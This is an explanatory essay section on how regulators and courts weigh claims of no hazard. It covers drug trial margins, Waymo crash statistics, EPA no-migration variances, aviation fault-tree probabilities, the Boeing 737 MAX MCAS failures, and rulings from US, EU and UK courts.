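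Meeting the 1.8 margin was not very reassuring by itself. In a trial of ITCA 650, an implant that slowly releases a diabetes drug, the estimated ratio was 1.21, or 21% more events. The upper end of the interval was 1.63, so the implant still met the first criterion. The FDA declined to approve it, and in 2023 its advisers voted 19 to 0 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks. The 2008 guidance had already warned that a worrying central estimate could matter even when the upper end was acceptable.

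In 2018 the FDA's advisers split over whether the large trials were still worthwhile, voting 10 to 9 to keep a requirement of this kind. The FDA had already lifted its restrictions on rosiglitazone, after a review of another trial did not confirm the higher risk of heart attacks. In March 2020 it withdrew the 2008 guidance and published a draft replacement without the two margins. In the draft, the FDA asks instead for at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug, with minimum numbers of older patients and of people with heart or kidney disease.

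With an equally large comparison group and 2% of patients having an event each year, there would be about 160 events, enough to exclude a ratio of 1.8 but far too few to exclude 1.3. The draft partly compensates by covering a wider range of harms in the patients most likely to suffer them. Whether this is a good trade depends on how well the earlier trials' results apply to the next drug. They are strong evidence about a drug of a familiar type but weaker evidence about one that works in a new way.

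### Miles without a driver

Driverless cars have built up an operating record on public roads. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used the same arithmetic as the rule of three to calculate how long such a record would need to be. Americans were dying in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate for driverless cars was no higher, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

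Fleets have since grown far beyond a hundred cars. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of September 2025. Even if there had been no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would have been about 2.4 per 100 million miles, twice the rate for human drivers.

Whether Waymo's record included any deaths depends on which crashes are counted. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then struck him. Leaving out both crashes seems fair when judging how well the software drives, but the national death rate includes people who were hit through no fault of their own. Counting both crashes raises the bound to about 5 per 100 million miles.

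Less serious crashes happen often enough to allow a much better comparison. By Waymo's figures for the 127 million miles, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had on comparable roads, and about 80% fewer with any injury. A small sample is unlikely to produce such a large difference by chance. As with the QT interval, the conclusion about a rare harm then rests on evidence about something more frequent. A car with far fewer serious injuries plausibly also causes fewer deaths, though a rare software fault could kill someone without first causing a series of minor crashes.

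A peer-reviewed analysis by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) broke down the first 56.7 million miles by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% rarer than for human drivers, with an interval from 87% to 99%. The analysis also found no statistically significant increase in any of eleven crash types. That is informative for the common types, but for the rare ones it is only a null result from a small sample. A margin set in advance would have shown which types had enough data to be informative.

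The crash rate for human drivers is also uncertain. Waymo has to report its crashes, but people do not report every minor crash to the police, so the researchers had to estimate the number of unreported ones. They also adjusted for where in each city the cars drove. Most of the miles were on city streets in places with little snow, so they do not support claims about icy motorways. Waymo's staff did the analysis, but the crash reports are public, so outsiders can check much of it.

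Waymo also keeps changing its software, so the total includes miles driven by many versions. As with the repairs Littlewood and Strigini discuss, the record of the old versions supports the new one only if the changes did not make it less safe. Pooling the miles is reasonable for estimating how the fleet has performed, but less so for predicting how it will perform after a major update.

A system can also have a good average safety record despite a specific fault. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. The buses' cameras had recorded the cars going past. Nobody was hurt, so the violations did not appear in the injury figures. Waymo recalled the software that December.

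## Models and probability estimates

Some harms are too slow or too rare to show up in a test. Nobody can watch a waste well for 10,000 years, and no manufacturer can fly an aircraft for a billion hours before selling it. Applicants who make claims about such harms therefore measure what they can, such as how fast water seeps through a rock sample or how often a sensor breaks, and use a model of the whole system to calculate whether or how often the harm should occur. The result can apply far beyond the measurements, but only if the model's assumptions still hold there.

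### The no-migration petition

American hazardous-waste law allows companies to make an unusually ambitious claim of no hazard. In 1984 Congress banned them from disposing of hazardous waste on or under land unless they first treat it to the EPA's standards. A company can petition the agency for an exemption if it shows, "to a reasonable degree of certainty", that no hazardous constituents will migrate out of the disposal unit for as long as the waste remains hazardous. Lead and arsenic are elements and do not break down, so for waste containing them that could mean forever.

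The no-migration claim allows trace amounts to escape. The company has to show that concentrations beyond the unit's boundary will not exceed health-based levels approved by the EPA (*No-Migration Variance From Land Disposal Restrictions for Clean Harbors Grassy Mountain, Utah*, 2025). The agency has therefore chosen an amount of harm that it treats as negligible, as Adelman's equivalence test requires.

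The eCFR's *Petitions to allow land disposal of a waste prohibited under subpart C* gives the requirements as of July 2026, in section 268.6 of the federal environmental regulations. The company must first identify the exact waste and the exact disposal unit. It must then analyse the waste's chemical and physical properties and describe the site, including what the air, soil and water already contain. Without that background, nobody could later tell a leak from older contamination. An approval covers only that waste in that unit.

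If the company relies on a simulation, it must calibrate the model for the specific waste and site, which usually means adjusting uncertain quantities until the model reproduces known data. It must also verify the model by comparing its results with measurements. The EPA must approve the sampling, testing and estimation methods. The company must also identify and quantify whatever contributes significantly to the uncertainty of its demonstration, and work out the consequences of predictable events such as earthquakes, floods and droughts.

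The company also needs a monitoring plan that would detect migration "at the earliest practicable time". The plan lists the monitoring stations, the equipment, the substances to look for and how often to look. The EPA can require monitoring for a period before the waste arrives.

If the company finds after approval that hazardous constituents have migrated, it must stop accepting the waste immediately and notify the EPA within ten days. The EPA then has 60 days to decide whether the company can resume. The company must also report within ten days if a condition differs from what it modelled or predicted, even if nothing has leaked. The EPA can respond by changing or revoking the approval.

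The second duty is especially useful because a prediction can prove wrong long before a leak occurs. If the water table rises when the model predicted it would fall, the model contains an error, and the company and the EPA have time to find it. BP had no comparable duty to report that the premises of its exploration plan had proved wrong.

A company representative must certify, under penalty of law, that they have personally examined the petition and believe it to be true. The EPA announces its intended decision and invites public comments. The exemption can last no longer than the site's waste permit, or ten years if the site is operating without a full permit.

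### Ten thousand years underground

Some companies use wells to pump liquid hazardous waste into deep rock. For these wells, federal regulations define "as long as the wastes remain hazardous" as 10,000 years, according to EPA's *The Impact of RCRA Land Disposal Restrictions on Class I Hazardous Waste*. The operator can show either that the waste will stay in the injection zone for that long or that chemical changes underground will make it harmless before it gets out.

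Both arguments depend heavily on geology. The waste has to go into porous rock that lies below the deepest source of drinking water and under a layer of shale, salt or other impermeable rock. The Gulf Coast has suitable rock and many factories that produce waste water. In January 2026 the EPA listed 43 no-migration petitions in nine states, 23 of them in Texas.

Suppose an operator's model predicts that waste will seep upward through 100 metres of shale at 1 millimetre a year. In 10,000 years the waste would rise 10 metres, well short of the top. If the shale lets fluid through ten times as easily as the operator assumed, the waste would rise 100 metres and reach the top at the end of that period. Geologists often find differences that large between samples of the same rock formation. Twenty years of monitoring would not show which speed is right, because at the expected speed the waste would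 have moved only 2 centimetres.

The rules for wells deal with this partly by requiring the operator to be cautious. Where the operator has no measurements from the site, it must use reasonably conservative values. It must also vary the uncertain inputs to see how much they affect the result, and base its demonstration on the cautious assumptions. In the example, an operator that could not rule out the faster seepage would have to assume it, and would have almost no margin left.

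An old oil well that was never properly plugged may run through the shale and let the waste bypass the rock. A model of seepage through intact rock does not account for this route, however cautious its assumptions about the shale. The operator therefore has to search the surrounding area for old wells and deal with any that could let the waste out.

The EPA grants exemptions for shorter periods than the 10,000 years covered by an operator's claim. PRIA's *EPA Approves 10,000-Year Hazardous Waste Injection in Michigan*, a summary by a service that tracks federal documents, describes an exemption that the agency approved in December 2025. An operator who wants it reissued must submit a new petition and a new demonstration by 31 July 2041. The EPA can therefore reconsider after less than 0.2% of the 10,000 years. This is prudent, but waste already injected will stay in the rock whatever the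 agency decides.

### Waste piles in Utah and Oklahoma

Clean Harbors runs hazardous-waste landfills at Grassy Mountain in Utah and Lone Mountain in Oklahoma. Workers at both sites mix waste with substances such as cement kiln dust, which keep toxic metals from leaching out. They keep each treated batch in the landfill in a "put pile" of about 35 cubic yards until tests show whether the treatment worked. If the batch passes, they move it elsewhere in the landfill for burial, generally within 45 days. If it fails, they can test it again, give it more time to harden or repeat the treatment.

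A pile that fails the treatment standard has been on the land illegally unless it has an exemption. Clean Harbors therefore petitioned the EPA for exemptions called no-migration variances, for Lone Mountain in 2023 and Grassy Mountain in 2024. In December 2025, the EPA proposed granting both and published the Lone Mountain proposal in the Federal Register (2025).

| | Grassy Mountain, Utah | Lone Mountain, Oklahoma |
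|---|---|---|
| Piles allowed at any one time | 250 | 100 |
| Groups of waste | 4 | 9 |
| Piles that met the treatment standard | 89% in 2022, 92% in 2023, 96% in January–March 2024 | 99% in 2022, 98% in 2023 |
| Longest normal storage | 6 months | 6 months (the company had asked for 12) |
| Average rainfall per year | 7.9 inches | 28 inches |
| Storm that the drainage must contain | The worst 24 hours in 100 years | The worst 24 hours in 25 years, or more if the permit requires it |

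The company claimed that no hazardous constituents would leave the piles, based on physical barriers and a short storage time. Each pile sits on a single sheet of polyethylene at least 20 mils (about half a millimetre) thick. Workers spray the pile with at least three-eighths of an inch of mortar, which hardens within a day in dry weather. In heavy rain or hard frost, they use plastic sheeting and sandbags until they can spray.

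Under EPA guidance, man-made barriers alone generally cannot support a no-migration claim, because a plastic sheet will fail long before lead stops being toxic. The agency made an exception for these piles because Clean Harbors would remove them within six months, well before the barriers wore out. The liners last for decades, and the mortar has lasted up to two years. The company therefore had to predict the plastic's behaviour only over those six months, for which it had evidence. At Lone Mountain, however, Oklahoma's environmental regulator can extend the six-month limit for a particular pile.

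The pass rates matter because a pile that meets the treatment standard does not need the exemption. Grassy Mountain's rate fell in the early 2020s, when some incoming waste contained more of certain toxic substances than expected, and recovered after the company adjusted its treatment. The EPA relied on the recent rate of more than 95%, but that rate is based on a short record. Five of 113 piles failed in the first three months of 2024, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 9%. At that rate, more than 20 of the 250 piles in place would hold waste that did not meet the standard.

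The EPA attached a condition that partly makes up for this. If more than 5% of piles fail their first test in any month, Clean Harbors must find the cause and change the treatment. At the early 2024 volume of about 38 piles a month, two failures would trigger an investigation.

Monitoring the barriers is harder. The EPA drew the boundary of each pile one inch below its liner, so waste that gets any further counts as having migrated. Inspectors must check each covered pile every day for cracks, seepage, exposed waste and signs of flooding. Workers must check the liner while they load it, but nobody can see a hole once it is under 35 cubic yards of waste. The company samples groundwater wells twice a year, but the wells are beyond the landfill's own thick liners and would probably not reveal a small leak from a pile. Those liners also make such a leak unlikely to hurt anyone. The evidence that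 the piles will not contaminate groundwater is therefore stronger than the evidence that nothing will cross a pile's boundary, which is what the law requires.

The EPA wrote very little about the uncertainty analysis in either proposal. For Grassy Mountain, it accepted an analysis because the company had already done the work for the permit covering the wider landfill. For Lone Mountain, it accepted the company's analysis in one sentence. The agency did not discuss which uncertainties mattered most or how large they were in either notice, although the petitions are publicly available.

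The proposals should have estimated the probability of severe storms. Over ten years, the chance of at least one storm worse than the drainage must contain is about 10% at Grassy Mountain. At Lone Mountain, the wetter site, it is about 34% under the minimum requirement. Such a storm would not necessarily wash waste off a pile, since the mortar might hold, but readers would want to know what the company expected to happen.

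Both variances are now final. The EPA approved Lone Mountain's without changes, effective 30 March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). It received one public comment, which it considered beyond the scope of the decision. The agency approved Grassy Mountain's in June, effective 23 July, according to PRIA's *EPA Allows Temporary Hazardous Waste Storage at Utah Site* (2026). That summary says "the waste won't leak or cause harm", leaving out both the "reasonable degree of certainty" and the conditions that made the EPA's finding defensible.

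### One in a billion flight hours

The EPA has never said what probability a "reasonable degree of certainty" corresponds to, but aviation regulators set the limit for "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion per flight hour.

The figure came from accident records. Large aircraft had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators did not want new designs to do worse, so they set a limit of one such accident per 10 million hours from all systems together. They then assumed a round number of about 100 possible catastrophic failures per aircraft and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each failure once per billion hours. An aircraft with 1,000 such failures, each exactly at its limit, would crash from them ten times as often as the regulators intended.

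Less serious failures can happen more often:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Noticeably smaller safety margin or more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew under severe strain, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

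As Littlewood and Strigini showed, nobody can confirm the last figure by testing the whole aircraft, so engineers calculate it, often with a fault tree. They write the disaster at the top of a diagram, list its direct causes below it, then list the causes of each of those, until they reach parts whose failure rates they know. They add the probabilities when any one of several events would be enough (a close approximation when the events are rare) and multiply them when several events must happen together.

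The calculation reaches such small numbers by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures. Suppose an aircraft loses control only if two sensors both fail, and each sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10 billion. That is one-tenth of the limit, and the manufacturer needed only enough testing to measure a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours.

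### When parts fail together

The two sensors may share a cause of failure, such as ice, a design fault or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both. If 1% of failures affect both sensors, they fail together about once in 10 million hours. That is a thousand times the rate from the first calculation and a hundred times the limit.

A third sensor would not help if the same 1% of failures hit all three. The failure rate calculated by assuming independence would fall to 1 in a million billion, but the real rate would stay at about 1 in 10 million.

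The two-sensor design meets the limit only if no more than about one sensor failure in 11,000 affects both sensors. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would require the manufacturer to observe about 33,000 sensor failures, none of which affected both. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that would take more than 3 billion hours of sensor operation, about as long as testing the whole aircraft. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with redundant software, and it is easy to overlook in a fault tree.

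Hidden failures have a similar effect. The figure of 1 in 10 billion assumes that both sensors work at the start of each hour. If mechanics check them only every 1,000 hours, and nothing warns the crew of a failure in between, each sensor has a 1% chance of failing before the next check. The chance that both fail before then is 1 in 10,000, an average of 1 in 10 million per flight hour, even if the failures are independent.

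Engineers look for shared causes of failure by checking whether supposedly separate parts use the same power supply, software or mounting, and what would happen if a tyre or an engine burst nearby. A shared cause led to the crash of United Airlines Flight 232 in 1989. The DC-10 had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, and its makers had considered the loss of all three so unlikely that the crew had no procedure for it. The fan of the tail engine broke apart, and the fragments cut the lines of all three systems. The crew steered with the remaining engines and reached an airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but 112 of the 296 people on board died.

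### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. In some steep nose-up manoeuvres, the engines' size and position made the nose tend to rise further. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

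On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died. Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX.

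Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. For normal flight it classified this as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it with the trim switches on the control column or by cutting power to the tail's motor. A major failure is allowed to occur once in 100,000 hours and to result from a single fault, so the classification made it acceptable for MCAS to depend on one sensor.

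The assumption about pilots mattered more than any calculation Boeing could have made about the sensor. Suppose, for illustration, that the sensor gives a dangerously false reading once in 100,000 hours. If one crew in 10,000 fails to recover, the aircraft crashes once in a billion hours, which meets the limit for catastrophic failures. If half of all crews fail, it crashes once in 200,000 hours. Three crews are known to have faced the failure in airline service, and two crashed. The third crew flew the Lion Air aircraft the evening before it became the first of the two to crash, and had an extra pilot in the cockpit.

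Boeing had tested its assumption in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that the simulations reproduced the movement of the tail without the sensor failure that would cause it. In a real aircraft, a false reading also shakes the control column to warn of a stall and sets off alerts about speed and altitude, so the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had to find one problem among several alarms. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed.

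Boeing had some evidence against its assumption. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, it could not have relied on a single sensor. As with the lithium-7 in the Castle Bravo bomb, the mistaken belief made the work that would have disproved it seem unnecessary.

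Indonesian investigators concluded in October 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. Other manufacturers could have made the same mistake in good faith. But Boeing had also made MCAS much more powerful during development, and some officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) who needed to know about the change did not. In 2021 the company admitted, in a settlement with prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.

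After the first crash, the FAA made its own calculation in December 2018 and estimated that, without a change to the software, the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The calculation assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would handle the failure correctly, now that the agency had told them what to do. Even with this optimistic assumption, the estimate was a clear warning, but the FAA judged that it had time and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

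Boeing rewrote the software before the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts off if they disagree by more than a set amount. It activates only once each time the aircraft reaches a high angle of attack, and it moves the tail only as far as pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

The Safety Board recommended that manufacturers consider the effect of every alert a failure would set off before assuming that pilots will respond correctly. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems and required the agency to review its assumptions about pilots. In 2024 the FAA revised its main rule on system safety. The rule now explicitly requires that no single failure have catastrophic results, however improbable the failure is, and it sets stricter limits on hidden failures. The ban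 on single failures still depends on correct classification, so it would have stopped the original MCAS only if Boeing had classified a mistaken activation as catastrophic.

### Inputs that need outside evidence

A model lets a company use tests it can afford to support claims about events it could never wait to observe. It also shows which tests are worth paying for, which a null result alone does not. In the example of the waste well, a tenfold error about the shale would change whether the model predicts that the waste gets out, so the operator should spend its money on more rock samples.

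But someone has to supply the model's inputs, and running it again will not reveal that one of them is wrong.

| Input | Why the model cannot check it | Where evidence can come from |
|---|---|---|
| The list of things that can go wrong | An event that nobody listed adds nothing to the total | Accident records, and reviewers who try to find what is missing |
| Independence of failures | The calculation multiplies the probabilities on the assumption that it holds | Inspections for shared parts, and records of failures in service |
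| How people will respond | The modeller enters the response as a number | Trials with ordinary operators who face the whole failure |
| How bad each outcome would be | The classification decides how much analysis follows | Tests that let the failure run its full course |
| Future conditions | The modeller calibrated the model on the past | Monitoring, with a duty to report wrong predictions |

A model can fit past data well and still contain some of these errors. Suppose the shale half a kilometre from the waste well has a crack that the waste will not reach for 300 years. Models with and without the crack may match the first 20 years of data equally well. The operator cannot use calibration to determine which model is right, although a seismic survey might reveal the crack.

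Varying the inputs has the same limit. An operator can try every plausible value for the shale and learn how much each one matters, but it cannot vary what the model leaves out. Boeing could have tried a hundred failure rates for the angle-of-attack sensor without learning anything about what a pilot does when several alarms go off at once.

Experience in service can expose such errors if people report it. The Lion Air crew who survived on 28 October 2018 stopped MCAS by cutting power to the tail's motor, then flew on to Jakarta with the control column shaking. They recorded the speed and altitude warnings in the maintenance log, but not the shaking or that they had cut the power. Mechanics worked on the faults in the log and released the aircraft for its flight the next morning.

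## How courts and treaty bodies judge the evidence

People who think a regulator has accepted a bad model or an untested assumption can challenge its decision in court. The judges ask whether the regulator applied the right standard of proof and gave adequate reasons, but they rarely decide whether the claim of no hazard is true. On scientific questions they usually defer to the regulator, meaning that they accept its judgment unless it is plainly unreasonable. The outcome depends on how strict the standard is and how closely the judges check that the regulator met it, so courts can reach different conclusions about similar evidence.

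### Buried waste that would release nothing

When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor, it has to consider the waste the reactor will produce. In the 1970s the country had nowhere to bury that waste permanently, so nobody could measure how well a burial site worked. The NRC addressed this in a general rule, with a table of the environmental effects of fuelling a typical reactor for a year. In the table, the NRC assumed that waste sealed in a permanent repository would release nothing. Like a categorical exclusion, this assumption applied to every plant, and the boards that licensed individual reactors could not reopen it.

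The US Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983) recounts that the evidence was thin at first. In 1974 the agency's staff simply believed that someone would develop the technology. By 1979 the NRC had studied one method closely, burial several hundred metres down in a bed of salt. The main danger was that water would get in, dissolve the waste and carry it to the surface. A geological fault, a meteor strike or people digging could let the water in. The NRC thought this improbable, partly because salt slowly deforms and closes some openings. Its staff had also modelled the flow of contaminated water from a failed repository and found the consequences insignificant. The NRC called the evidence that it would find a suitable site "tentative but favorable".

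The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in 1982 because it kept these uncertainties from ever affecting a licensing decision. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0. Nobody seriously disputed that zero release was the more likely outcome, so the question was whether the NRC could leave the remaining doubt out of individual licensing decisions.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave three reasons why it could. The NRC had made the assumption for a limited purpose, and separate programmes would choose the disposal method and the site. The assumption was also a single line in an otherwise pessimistic table, which counted all the radioactive gases in the used fuel as escaping before the repository was sealed. Finally, the NRC was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court should generally be "at its most deferential".

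The second reason is weak because an overestimate of the gas that escapes in the first few years is not evidence about leaks after sealing, which would harm different people, perhaps thousands of years later. The third reason oddly gives an agency the most freedom on the claims that are hardest to test. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, had complained that the table concealed the real decision, which was whether to license any reactors before solving the waste problem.

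### Used fuel with nowhere to go

The salt repository for used reactor fuel never opened. Congress instead chose Yucca Mountain, a volcanic rock site in Nevada, which the Obama administration abandoned. The fuel stayed at the power plants, in deep pools of water and later in dry casks. In December 2010 the NRC nevertheless found that a repository would be available "when necessary", and that plants could safely store their fuel for at least 60 years after their licences ended. Several states, a Native American community living beside a reactor and environmental groups sued. In *New York v. NRC* (2012), the D.C. Circuit rejected both findings.

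The judges found three gaps in the analysis. The NRC had not considered what would happen if the government never built a repository, although decades of failed attempts made that a real possibility. It had dismissed the danger of leaking pools because earlier leaks had done negligible harm, but the court said this did not show how the pools would behave over another 60 years. It had also dismissed pool fires as very improbable without examining what a fire would do. The court held that an agency must consider both the probability and the consequences of a harm, unless the probability is so low that the risk is negligible whatever the consequences.

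The NRC was making predictions about nuclear waste in this case too, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that it owed the agency deference. The cases differed because in 1983 the NRC had a study of what would happen if its assumption proved wrong, but in 2012 it had not studied what would happen if the country had no repository.

The NRC stopped issuing final reactor licences that depended on the findings while it wrote a full environmental impact statement, which took about two years. The statement covered storage for 60 years, for another century after that, and indefinitely. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit upheld it, including its assumption that someone would always be looking after the fuel. That assumption is at least as bold as assuming zero release, but the agency had now stated it openly and explained it.

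### Deference after the Utah railway case

In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to be even more deferential. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal board that approves railways had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, which covered the line itself but did not fully analyse the extra drilling it would encourage or the refining of the oil in other states. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval, holding that the board should have fully analysed both.

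All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects that its own decision does not authorise. He also told courts to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about the scope and detail of an environmental study. He added that a flawed study need not invalidate an approval unless there is reason to think the agency would have decided differently with a better one. The other three justices reached the same result on the narrower ground that the board had no power to reject the railway over what others did with the oil.

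The ruling does not overturn *New York v. NRC*. A fire in a fuel pool is an effect of the reactor that the NRC licenses, so the agency couldn't attribute it to someone else's project. But it is now harder to challenge an agency for writing too little about a hazard it has addressed. Challengers would also face the 2023 change to the statute, which limits when an agency must do new research.

A court's deference to the agency matters only if someone is entitled to bring the case. In June 2025 the Supreme Court, in *NRC v. Texas*, rejected a challenge by Texas and a landowner to a temporary store for used nuclear fuel because neither had become a party to the NRC's licensing proceeding. The citizens' groups at Oyster Creek had found it hard to get the agency to hear an objection, and opponents who fail at that stage may now lose access to the courts as well.

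### Cockles and reasonable scientific doubt

European conservation law applies a much stricter standard. In 1999 and 2000 the Dutch government licensed a group of companies to dredge cockles by machine in the Wadden Sea, a shallow stretch of the Dutch coast where large numbers of birds feed. Two conservation groups objected that the dredging permanently damaged the seabed and took food from oystercatchers and eider ducks.

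Most of the available studies did not clearly show significant harm to the ecosystem. Dutch policy gave nature the benefit of the doubt only if the best information left "obvious doubt" about whether the fishing was harmless. As safeguards, the government had permanently closed some areas to the boats and, in lean years, reserved enough cockles and mussels to meet 60% of the birds' average food needs. It reasoned that the birds could also eat other shellfish.

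In *Waddenvereniging and Vogelbeschermingsvereniging* (2004), usually known as *Waddenzee*, a Dutch court asked the European Court of Justice how certain the government had to be that a project would not harm a protected site. The European court set two tests. A project needs a full assessment unless objective information excludes a significant effect on the site. After the assessment, the authorities may approve the project only if they are certain that it will not harm the site's integrity, which means that "no reasonable scientific doubt remains". Inconclusive studies are therefore a reason to refuse. The same studies might well satisfy an American court, which would ask only whether the government had considered the evidence and given a rational explanation.

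The companies' past operation did not exempt them from an assessment either, though it might still be evidence of safety. Boats had dredged the area for many years, and the government argued that an old activity that had not grown was not a new "project". The court held that each yearly licence could count as a new project, because each required a new decision about whether and where boats could fish.

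The Dutch government ended mechanical cockle dredging in the Wadden Sea from 2005. Later judgments of the European court have applied the test to other kinds of evidence:

| Case | Argument for approval | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| *Sweetman* (2013), on a bypass near Galway in Ireland | The road would destroy only about 1.5 of the site's 270 hectares of limestone pavement, a rare habitat | Permanent loss of a priority habitat can harm a site's integrity even if the area is small; an assessment may have no gaps |
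| *People Over Wind* (2018), on a cable for an Irish wind farm | Measures to keep sediment out of a river would protect its rare mussels, so the project needed no full assessment | The developer cannot use protective measures to avoid the assessment that would test whether they work |
| *Coöperatie Mobilisation for the Environment* (2018), on nitrogen pollution in the Netherlands | A national programme would cut nitrogen in future, which left room for new farms and roads now | An authority can count a future benefit only if it is certain at the time of the assessment |

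The second ruling matters most for claims of no hazard. Applicants often say that a harm will not occur because they will take precautions. Under the judgment, that claim must be examined and cannot be used to avoid an examination. In December 2024 the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled similarly on businesses that offset new nitrogen emissions by reducing others at the same site. They can no longer use the offset to show that they need no permit, but they can rely on it, under conditions, when applying for one.

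Courts can defer to an authority even when the legal standard is strict. The European court usually interprets the law and leaves national judges to apply it, and those judges may examine the authority's conclusion only lightly. In *Smyth* (2015), a case about new houses near protected sites in Devon, the English Court of Appeal accepted that the authority had to rule out reasonable scientific doubt. But it held that the authority decides whether such doubt exists, and that judges should intervene only if its answer is irrational. A challenger therefore has to show much more than that some scientists still have doubts.

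### Austria's objection to Hinkley Point C

In October 2011 the French company EDF Energy applied to build two reactors at Hinkley Point in Somerset. Its environmental statement said that significant effects on other countries were "not considered likely", and the British government agreed. This conclusion had legal consequences because the Espoo Convention, a 1991 United Nations treaty, requires a country to notify and consult its neighbours about certain projects that are likely to cause significant harm across a border. EU law had a similar rule.

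Austria, which has no nuclear power, took part in the environmental assessment and disputed the claim. *Hinkley Point C* (Becker, 2013), an expert statement for Austria's environment agency, examined EDF's evidence about severe accidents. EDF and the reactor's designer, Areva, said they had "practically eliminated" accidents with a large early release. They also put the probability of a severe accident with a high release of radioactive caesium below 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. For two reactors over 60 years, that is a chance below about 1 in 80,000.

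Becker argued that the calculation could not support EDF's use of it, because it omitted some hazards and dealt inadequately with others, including failures with a shared cause. She did not offer a higher figure, and she considered a probability calculated for such a rare event a rough indication rather than a measurement. Britain's nuclear regulator had approved the design in December 2012 but left open 26 findings on severe accidents and the containment, and 46 on the probability analysis. The regulator did not consider these findings serious enough to delay construction, but Becker thought they left the practical elimination of a large early release unproven.

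She then asked what such an accident would do to Austria. The flexRISK research project had simulated how radioactive material from European reactors would spread in about 1,000 weather situations. It assumed a release of 53 petabecquerels of caesium-137 from the older Hinkley Point B station, which Becker thought comparable to the releases in EDF's own analysis of the new reactors. In the simulation, about 1,000 becquerels landed on each square metre of most of Austria. Chernobyl left roughly twenty times as much on average, but the Austrian government would still have had to act, because measures to protect farm produce start at 650. Becker recommended that EDF add a worst-case release to its environmental assessment before Britain granted further permissions.

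The British planning authorities answered that such an accident was too improbable to count as a likely effect. They also left reactor safety to the nuclear regulators. Under national planning policy, the application's examiners were to assume that those regulators would do their work properly. The government approved the project on 19 March 2013 without the worst-case analysis.

Becker claimed that nobody could exclude a severe accident, and Britain claimed that one was very unlikely. Both claims can be true, so the dispute was about what "likely" means when the harm would be very large.

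### One accident, several rulings

An Taisce, Ireland's national trust, asked the English courts to cancel the approval. It relied on *Waddenzee*, in which the European court had read "likely to have a significant effect" to cover any effect that objective information could not exclude. The court had also remarked that the EU's general law on environmental assessment used essentially similar wording. An Taisce argued that Britain therefore had to consult Ireland unless it could rule out a severe accident.

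The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in August 2014. It held that "likely" required a real risk, which could be well below 50%, but that the government did not have to show zero risk. It also held that the minister could take the nuclear regulators into account when judging how likely an accident was, even though they had not finished their work on the detailed design. According to the Consultation Institute, a British organisation that advises on public consultation, the claim also failed at the Supreme Court.

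The English judges had to decide whether the government had acted lawfully, not whether Becker or EDF was right about the reactor or whether the project was a good idea. In 2025, the Court of Appeal's *Andrew Boswell, R (on the application of) v The Secretary of State* repeated, in a dispute over a gas-fired power station, that the judges' task in such cases is to decide whether the government acted lawfully.

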